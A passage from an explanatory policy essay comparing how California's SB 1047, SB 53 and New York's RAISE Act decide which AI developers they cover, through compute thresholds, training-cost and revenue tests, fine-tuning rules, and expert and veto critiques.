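# How coverage triggers changed from California's SB 1047 to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

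## What is a coverage trigger, and which laws are compared here?

A coverage trigger is the test in a law that decides who must obey it. Every regulatory statute has one, usually in the definitions, and it matters as much as the duties because they have no effect if the law covers no one. Since 2024, the legislatures of California and New York have passed three bills on the most powerful AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. All three bills respond to the worry that such a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack with no human in charge, and they put safety duties on the company that trains the model.

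The three bills differ in how they determine which companies they cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, based coverage on how much computation went into a model and what that computation cost. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as it stood in March 2026, kept a computation test and added a test of the developer's revenue.

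A coverage trigger is model-based if it measures something about the model, and developer-based (some writers say entity-based) if it measures something about the company. Developer-based tests are common in ordinary business law, especially as small-business exemptions. Suppose a city requires bakeries to print the ingredients on every bag, but exempts any bakery that takes in less than $1 million a year. An inspector can tell whether a bakery is exempt by checking its accounts, without looking at the bread. If the city exempted small loaves instead, the inspector would have to weigh loaves, and a national chain that sold only rolls would be exempt.

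Lawmakers face the same choice with AI developers. Under a purely model-based trigger, the law covers a well-funded start-up with no sales once it trains a large enough model, but never covers a rich company that trains only small ones. A trigger based only on revenue would cover large companies outside the AI industry, such as supermarkets. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act therefore use both tests. They cover a developer if it trains a model with enough computation, and they impose the full set of duties, rather than a lighter one, if its revenue also exceeds $500 million.

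### Training compute and the size of 10^26

During training, a model processes a large amount of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make it up. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), because most of the operations are arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. All three bills set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

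According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 10,000 of those chips for a year, and real training runs are slower. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of that size would cost about $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 an hour for a newer chip, which they called rather optimistic. The estimate covers only the final large run, not salaries or earlier experiments.

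FLOP measures the total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP per second measures speed. The two are easily confused. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, gives SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", although it uses the correct unit eleven pages earlier when describing SB 53. Taken literally, the mistaken threshold would require a computer as fast as about 320 billion A100s running at once, so no developer would qualify.

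A threshold based on total training compute must also define which stages of training count. Developers begin with pre-training, which is long and expensive, and then refine the model in further rounds, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute, and measuring every refined version afresh would burden the many firms that adapt someone else's model. But they also cite estimates that refinement can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, a gain that counting only pre-training would miss. The preamble to the EU's AI Act favours counting all the compute used to improve a model before release. New York's amended text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). *New York's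 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, traces this wording almost word for word to SB 53.

### Why lawmakers measure compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it. As the compute used to train a model grows, its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls in a regular way that researchers describe with scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it, and its failures will affect more people because more people will depend on it. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that these relationships are all imprecise and that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

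Much of the case for using training compute is therefore practical. Developers can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so to budget for chips. A law can then impose duties during training, such as guarding the model against theft, when there is no finished model whose abilities could be tested. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

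Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it gets a worse model. Toner and Fist were less confident in their post for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which drew on workshops with academics, campaigners and industry, including technical staff from Microsoft and OpenAI. They warned that once strict duties depend on a compute figure, developers will find creative ways to count their compute. They cited the American rule that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large sums into smaller ones.

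The two positions are compatible because Heim and Koessler are discussing the compute a developer uses, while Toner and Fist are discussing the compute it declares. In 2024 there was still no standard method for measuring compute. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little while the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year. That is fair for a model far above the threshold, but the method could determine whether the law covers a model just under it.

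A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for two reasons. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold. That is a reason to lower it. But chips also get cheaper, so smaller organisations can afford enough compute to exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

Toner and Fist found compute thresholds appealing partly because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level automatically exempts small developers. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, their $70 million training run would cost about $35 million after 2.1 years and $17.5 million after 4.2. A fixed compute threshold therefore eventually stops exempting small developers, and a legislature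 that wants to keep exempting them has to include a dollar threshold, such as one based on revenue.

Better measures of danger exist, but they are harder to take. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops discussed scores on ability tests, development cost and how widely people use a model. Heim and Koessler would still use compute to select models for closer examination, but would base the required safeguards on evaluations of each model. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which similarly uses a simple count to require online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

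### The two earlier thresholds

The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than that many operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate rule in the order covered large computing clusters and measured operations per second, which may be where some of the confusion over units began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remained in state bills.

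The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The compute used in the largest training runs is growing fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth.

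The expert group that California's governor convened after vetoing SB 1047 pointed out that European regulators may also consider criteria other than the EU figure, including a model's size, test results and number of business users. Although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names the AI Act as one of the inspirations for SB 53, California kept the American figure, and so did New York.

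### The three bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both California bills. Bustamante's *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (2024) reports that SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and then, as amended, the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the law firm Crowell's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year later.

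Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in New York. The Assembly bill dates from early March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025), and the Senate bill followed three weeks later. Both houses passed the act on the same day in June. The legislature sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025), and she signed it ten days later.

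| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 (Assembly), 27 March 2025 (Senate) |
| Passed | 28 August 2024 (Assembly), then the Senate | 13 September 2025 | 12 June 2025 |
| Vetoed or signed | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 |
| Amended | 15 August 2024, before final passage | Last on 5 September 2025, before final passage | 27 March 2026, after signing |
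| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The RAISE Act was amended after it was signed because of a New York custom called the chapter amendment. The governor and legislative leaders informally agree on changes to a bill, and she signs it on that basis. The sponsors promise that both houses will pass a second bill making those changes in the next session, but only the informal agreement holds the parties to this. The first bill stands as law until the governor signs the second.

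Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government, explains in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) that these amendments are negotiated in private and range from correcting cross-references to reversing a bill's purpose. Hochul uses them more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate.

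Because of this custom, the RAISE Act coverage trigger that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was in force for eight days, on a plain count of days. The text Hochul signed in December, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. The second bill cleared its second chamber on 11 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the starting date did not move to 1 January 2027 until Hochul signed that bill on 27 March.

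## What did SB 1047 measure, and why was a dollar figure added?

SB 1047 placed its duties on developers of "covered models", a term the legislature redefined several times during 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, from the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February to the enrolled text of 3 September, the final version that goes to the governor. The definition always included a test of training compute. It also included a test of the model's expected performance until June, when the legislature replaced that test with one of training cost.

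| Version | Test for a newly trained model | Treatment of fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance or general capability | Exempt from most duties, however much extra training they received |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | As in February |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Exemption ends above 25% of the original model's compute |
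| 18 June (committee's proposed text) | As on 5 June, but an agency may reset the compute figure from 2027 | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations |
| 3 September (enrolled) | As on 18 June | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if the cost also exceeds $10 million |

### Compute or similar performance

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly to such a model on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their best models. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark could still qualify if it had "similar general capability", a phrase the bill did not define.

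The performance test kept the threshold from becoming outdated as algorithms improved. Because the February text referred to what 10^26 operations could achieve "in 2024", a model that later matched that performance with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered.

The drawback was that developers could not be sure whether the law applied to them. SB 1047's duties began before training, when there was no model to test, so a developer had to forecast benchmark scores. By 16 April the legislature had dropped the general-capability test and tied the forecast more closely to compute. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training compute was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer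 still had to forecast performance, but could base the estimate on its compute budget and the efficiency of its methods. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 with this definition, before it contained any dollar figure for training cost.

### Compute and cost

The Assembly added the dollar figure. Under the 5 June version of the bill, a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud market prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. The legislature removed the performance test but missed a cross-reference, so a clause exempting some weaker models still mentioned the benchmarks "relevant under" a definition that no longer contained any.

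SB 1047's cost test counted only the computing used in training and left out salaries and data, which made it narrower than some summaries suggest. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm's briefing, for example, describes models that "cost over $100 million to develop". The bill also valued computing at market prices, regardless of what the developer paid, so a company that ran its own chips cheaply could not use its lower costs to get under the threshold.

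The June version used prices "at the time of training", which is ambiguous if prices fall during a months-long training run. Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee changed this to the start of training. "Average market price" remained ambiguous because cloud companies charge much more per hour on demand than under a long contract, and the definition did not specify which prices to average. The enrolled text used a similar valuation to limit fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the market price of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

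### The reasons given for the dollar figure

Supporters of the bill used the dollar figure to reassure small companies. Since February, the bill's opening findings had stated that start-ups and academic researchers, as well as large companies, should have access to AI innovation and compute. In a statement to the Assembly committee, Wiener promised guardrails around "the largest, most powerful AI systems" and offered start-ups a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI start-ups, and everyone who just builds applications on AI models, would have "little or no new duties" because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million.

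The fullest defence is *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June. To correct what it called "commentary, consternation, and misconception" about the bill, the committee first said that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that only a future act of the legislature could change this figure. It also said the most advanced models at the time were at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. In August, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, likewise told journalists in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that no available model would reach the threshold.

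A dollar figure is easier for founders to apply than a count of operations, because few know how many operations their training run will take, but all know whether they can spend $100 million on it. The figure also keeps small companies exempt as chips get cheaper.

Encode Justice, a youth organisation and one of the bill's official co-sponsors, made a slightly different claim in its letter to the committee, writing that models above 10^26 operations "would cost at least $100 million". If that were always true, the dollar threshold would be redundant, but whether it is true depends on the price of computing.

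### What 10^26 operations cost

The inputs in this calculation are illustrative. If one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 a chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so a developer who exceeds 10^26 operations passes both tests. At $1, the same run costs about $69 million, and the law does not cover it.

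The two tests coincide at $1.44 an hour, where 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. If the law requires a model to meet both tests, as SB 1047 did from June, the compute test determines coverage above that price and the cost test determines it below. The last two columns of the table give the amount of compute above which a model is covered if the law requires both tests ("and") or either one ("or").

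| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations $100 million buys | Line with "and" | Line with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

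Prices in 2024 were already near the point where the tests coincide. Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate, at $1.80 an hour, implies a chip delivering about 7 × 10^14 operations a second. On those optimistic inputs, the cost test set the limit from the day the legislature adopted it, and a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations without being covered. On the slower chip at $2 an hour, the cost test had no effect yet.

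If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $139 million in mid-2024 (the $2 row) to $100 million in about a year. The dollar figure would then set the threshold, which would rise by about 39% a year and reach roughly 3.8 × 10^26 operations by mid-2029.

### Mowshowitz's objection to "and"

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, noticed the change immediately. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he wrote that the "and", where there could have been an "or", "makes my heart sink". He compared the old and new definitions under the heading "The Big Flip" and wrote that the change "severely weakens" the bill.

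The law would weaken over time, as the objection claims, in the sense that developers could use more and more compute without being covered. If passing either 10^26 operations or $100 million were enough for coverage, the compute threshold could never rise above 10^26. Requiring both lets the threshold rise without limit as computing gets cheaper. Indexing the $100 million to inflation raises it slightly further. At 3% a year, the dollar figure would reach about $116 million after five years, and the compute threshold would rise by the same 16%.

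The June amendment also removed the performance test, which probably mattered more. Suppose, again for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. By mid-2027 a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25. The cost test would by then have raised the threshold to about 1.9 × 10^26, about fifteen times the compute used for the new model. Better algorithms account for a factor of eight in that gap, and cheaper computing for a factor of about two. Changing "and" to "or" would have removed only the factor of two, so the new model would still have escaped coverage, but the performance test that the Senate had passed would have covered it.

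The same example shows why a start-up would have wanted that test removed. At mid-2027 prices the model would cost about $6 million to train, so under the April definition a company that could raise that much would have had to meet the full duties of SB 1047. Any rule that keeps covering a fixed level of ability must eventually cover small companies, because that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. Wiener could not both promise start-ups a permanent exemption and keep covering all models at the 2024 level of ability, and from June the bill kept the exemption.

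The bill did not weaken relative to the largest models, because the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year, much faster than 39%. If the biggest run of mid-2024 used 10^25 operations, as the committee's estimate implies, a model would pass 10^26 after about 20 months at that rate, and would pass the rising line created by the cost test after about 22. The dollar figure would therefore have delayed the law's first effect by only two or three months. If growth continued at that pace, the largest run would be more than twenty times above the line by mid-2029.

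The objection is therefore serious if the worry is that any model above a certain ability can help someone build a biological weapon, because the bill would have left out more such models every year. It is less serious if the worry is about unfamiliar abilities that appear first in the largest models, since the bill would have continued to cover the companies that build those models. SB 1047 listed specific harms, including weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that cause at least $500 million in damage. Those harms are just as serious when a cheaper model helps cause them, so Mowshowitz had the better argument, judging by the harms the bill listed.

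Mowshowitz supported the bill anyway. In *Guide to SB 1047*, written after further amendments, he called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

### What an agency could change from 2027

The Assembly committee knew that a fixed compute threshold could prove too high or too low. It thought it conceivable that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, could one day cause critical harm. It thought it equally possible that models trained with 10^26 operations would prove harmless, in which case testing them would only overwhelm the regulator. Its amendments therefore let a new Frontier Model Division reset the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027.

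The August amendments removed that planned division from the bill and gave the task to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The enrolled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the agency to update the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuned models by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry, government bodies and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force until it acted.

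The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were to change only with California's consumer price index, starting in 2026. The Future of Life Institute presented this as a guarantee that there would "always be a $100 million monetary threshold".

Because a model had to pass both tests, this guarantee meant that in practice the agency could have narrowed the law's coverage but not widened it. Lowering the compute figure has no effect once it is below what $100 million buys. On the illustrative inputs, $100 million would buy about 1.6 × 10^26 operations by January 2027, so any figure at or below 10^26 would have covered exactly the same models. For the European figure of 10^25 to be effective in California, computing on the same chip would have had to cost more than $14 an hour. Raising the figure, say to 10^27, would still have released developers from the law.

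The committee anticipated part of this, noting that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and models of that size proved dangerous, the cost threshold "may need to be updated through legislative action". On these figures, the cost was about a year away from falling below $100 million.

### The line for fine-tuned models

Anyone can download an open model, whose trained parameters are public, and train it further, so a law on new models also needs a rule for modified ones. The February version of the bill treated every modified copy of a model as a "derivative" and exempted derivatives from most duties. A company could have taken someone else's model, doubled its training, and remained exempt.

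The June print ended the exemption once fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. A percentage is hard to apply because the person doing the fine-tuning has to know the original figure, which developers often keep secret. The June print therefore required the original developer to give others enough information to determine whether they had exceeded the threshold. It did not settle whether the original training counted towards the 10^26 operations that the modified model needed to be covered.

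The Assembly committee replaced the percentage threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed one. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. The two thresholds are equal when the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the fixed one is stricter for larger originals. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, while the fixed threshold stays at 3 × 10^25.

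The committee doubted its own fine-tuning threshold, which was almost a third of 10^26 operations. The original developer stayed responsible for what other people did to its model below that threshold, and the committee was "not clear" that any developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments). It also cited OpenAI's own guidance that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the original data. The threshold could therefore help a regulator identify who had invested heavily in a model, but was of very little use for identifying who had made it dangerous.

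In June the fine-tuning rule still had no dollar figure, so the committee's assurance about $100 million was incomplete. On the illustrative chip, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 an hour or $21 million at $1. The whole model would have cost more than $100 million, but the company that fine-tuned it and took on the duties might have spent a fifth of that.

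The August amendments added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, explained that the floor was meant to protect open-source developers and that no agency could change it, so "smaller fine-tuning runs will never produce obligations". The floor made no difference at 2024 prices, since 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million only if computing cost less than about $0.48 an hour. But it limited how far the agency could later lower the fine-tuning threshold. At $2 an hour, the floor would have blocked any reduction below about 7 × 10^24 operations.

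Calvin described a second change for open-source developers. Someone who downloads a model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had, so the amended bill counted only the compute each person added. This could encourage the splitting that Toner and Fist warned about, in which several firms each do a share of the work. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to prevent it. The bill's definition of "person" also helped, because it included a group "acting in concert".

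Other parts of the August text were less carefully drafted. The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which in June had included any copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The enrolled text kept that ceiling but added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy someone fine-tuned for $50,000 was no longer a derivative, unless the person also combined it with other software. This was probably a mistake, because the committee had worried most about such cheap modifications. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech gave 3 × 10^25 operations as the minimum for a fine-tuned derivative, but the enrolled text made it the maximum.

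### Lobbying over who was covered

The industry's formal opposition in June came from trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator do not appear in the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. The list records only positions filed with the committee, so these companies may have lobbied elsewhere.

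The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, objected to the kind of trigger the bill used. It wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A Colorado bill took roughly that approach, regulating models by business sector or application (Foley & Lardner, 2024). California's legislature instead kept the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, which appear in both Foley & Lardner's account of the 3 July version and the enrolled text.

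One amendment to SB 1047 can be matched to a letter from the Chamber of Commerce, though it was not the change the Chamber's members wanted. Until June, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model that lacked hazardous capabilities. The Chamber complained that developers had to claim it before training, when they could not yet test the model, and called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Assembly committee quoted the complaint, agreed with it, and removed the exemption. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to carry out risk assessments, even if the model might have qualified for the exemption.

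The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that exempting derivatives favoured the largest companies, because it was easier to build on an existing model than to train a rival. The committee narrowed the treatment of derivatives but gave a different reason. Under the old wording, a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware, call the copy a derivative and escape most of the bill. The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer", which had excluded computing clusters, because it feared that OpenAI might buy a cluster, train its next model there and claim not to be a developer.

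It is less clear where the two dollar figures came from. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition acknowledged that recent amendments "take important steps in responding to the open-source community", but did not single out the $100 million test and remained worried about start-ups. The committee defended that test at length but did not say that anyone had requested it. Calvin credited the $10 million floor to conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders", but did not name any company or group that had asked for it.

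## What did the veto, the expert report and outside proposals say about whom to cover?

Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was its coverage trigger. Within ten months of his veto, an expert group he had commissioned and two writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published advice on which developers a law should cover. All doubted that training compute was a sufficient test, but they disagreed about what should replace or accompany it.

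### Newsom's objections

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law could set thresholds by the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, as SB 1047 did, or it could "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He wanted the law to evaluate actual risks.

Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model is used in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that SB 1047 would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them.

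The claim about specialised models is plausible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. SB 1047 would not have covered a specialised system like this, since even the largest general-purpose models available in August 2024 were below its compute threshold.

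Newsom's complaints, however, imply that SB 1047 covered both too few developers, because small models can be dangerous, and too many, because large models often do harmless work. A law that measured risk directly could in principle fix both faults, but it would have to determine who does the measuring. If every developer must test its models to find out whether the law applies, the law already imposes a duty on every developer. A compute threshold avoids this by using an easy measurement to decide who must do the more demanding testing. Newsom did not say what other measurement could serve that purpose.

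Newsom's point about settings works best for a system with a single use. One customer may use a general-purpose model to summarise emails while another uses it to assess loan applications, and the developer cannot foresee every use during training. SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, so the customer summarising emails would have had few or none. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied that the alternative was to let companies develop systems unsafely and then restrict their use, "with no way to enforce that on users".

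Newsom also wanted the law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have partly done this by having an agency update its compute figures every year, but the agency could not have replaced compute with a different measure.

The veto explains why Wiener needed a different trigger in his next bill, but the message contains no argument for the revenue test he chose. Newsom mentioned companies mainly to praise them, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Revenue is less closely tied to "actual risks" than compute is. If two companies train identical models, the models are equally dangerous, but a revenue test may cover only one of the companies. A revenue test also does nothing about small, dangerous models, and it may exempt the companies most likely to build them.

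Newsom was open to another bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might need to act without Congress. He asked three experts to advise on how to do so: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment.

### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

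The group released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it has a section on "scoping", its term for deciding which companies must meet which obligations.

They define a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Some thresholds spare small organisations. For example, federal labour law exempts American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Others focus regulators on the organisations that matter most, such as banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which the Federal Reserve supervises more closely. Both of these thresholds are based on attributes of the company rather than its products.

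Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI into four families and give a parallel for each from another area of law.

| Family | Possible test for AI | Parallel elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with 10 or fewer employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing a model | Plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant, need a permit |
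| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties |

Cost-level and model-level tests are both model-based, since they measure the model or the resources used to build it. SB 1047 used two cost-level tests, compute and dollars. Newsom's call to evaluate actual risks suggests model-level tests. His concern about the settings where models are used suggests impact-level tests, because Bommasani and colleagues include the type of use in that category, as well as the number of users.

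They start from the rule that a threshold should match the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can use headcount or revenue. If they want to prevent the misuse of a dangerous ability, they should test models for that ability. If they fear widespread disruption, they should look at how widely people use a model. A single law may have several of these purposes, and the authors doubt that any one measure can serve them all.

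They then add three practical criteria:

- **Determination time.** A developer can estimate compute before training, but can evaluate a model only after building it and count users only after releasing it. A law cannot sensibly impose duties on how a company chooses its training data if the company learns that the law applies only after release.
- **Measurability.** People must agree on how to measure the quantity, or disputes over method will stall the law.
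- **External verifiability.** Outsiders should be able to check the figure. Earlier AI policy in New York showed that if companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may do nothing to comply.

Bommasani and colleagues do not assess revenue against these criteria, but revenue would meet them well. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, accounting rules define the figure, and auditors and tax authorities can check it. These are practical reasons for a revenue test even if revenue has no link to danger.

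### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that legislators should not use training compute alone to decide whom to cover. They acknowledged the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler had described. But models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold outdated. Legislators also cannot tell from compute how many people will use a model or for what.

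Two newer developments strengthened their criticism. Developers were shifting compute from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. They were also using more synthetic data, which models generate for training, and more distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. A distilled model can gain abilities that took far more compute to create than its own training run used. If the law counts only that run, a capable model can fall below the threshold.

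Bommasani and colleagues therefore thought compute thresholds, "if used at all", might work best as an "initial filter" to pick out developers for a closer look. They cited Heim and Koessler, who had reached a similar view. They still considered compute perhaps the most attractive cost-level measure, because dataset sizes and spending are hard to compare across developers. Their criticisms apply to SB 1047's $100 million test as well as its compute test.

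When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, a later test can release harmless large models, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches that test. To catch such models, a law needs either a low first threshold or another way to cover them. The EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel alert regulators to a model that the Act's numerical thresholds miss.

The expert report's section on scoping was among those that changed between the draft and the final version. Some respondents had called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others had wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all agreed that the thresholds have significant flaws. The final version criticizes relying on compute alone more strongly. It also puts more emphasis on updating thresholds, and says legislators should be able to change "the metrics altogether" as well as the numbers.

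### The caution against company-size tests

Bommasani and colleagues had suggested using revenue to protect start-ups, but they judged "generic developer-level thresholds" to be "generally undesirable". They wrote that such thresholds may miss small companies that build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. The thresholds may also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because a company's total revenue or headcount is a poor measure of its AI work.

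This caution applies only to "generic" business measures, meaning customary ones that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so it leaves room for a measure such as spending on AI research. A law can also avoid covering firms in other industries by adding a compute test, as SB 53 does. Combining the tests does not help cover the small developer of a dangerous model, who may now escape by having either too little compute or too little revenue. California's business groups later quoted the caution in a letter criticising SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

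### The case for regulating the company

On 7 July 2025, three weeks after the California Report, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a direct argument for developer-based triggers. Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047 and co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use proxies, but argue that training compute had become a bad one.

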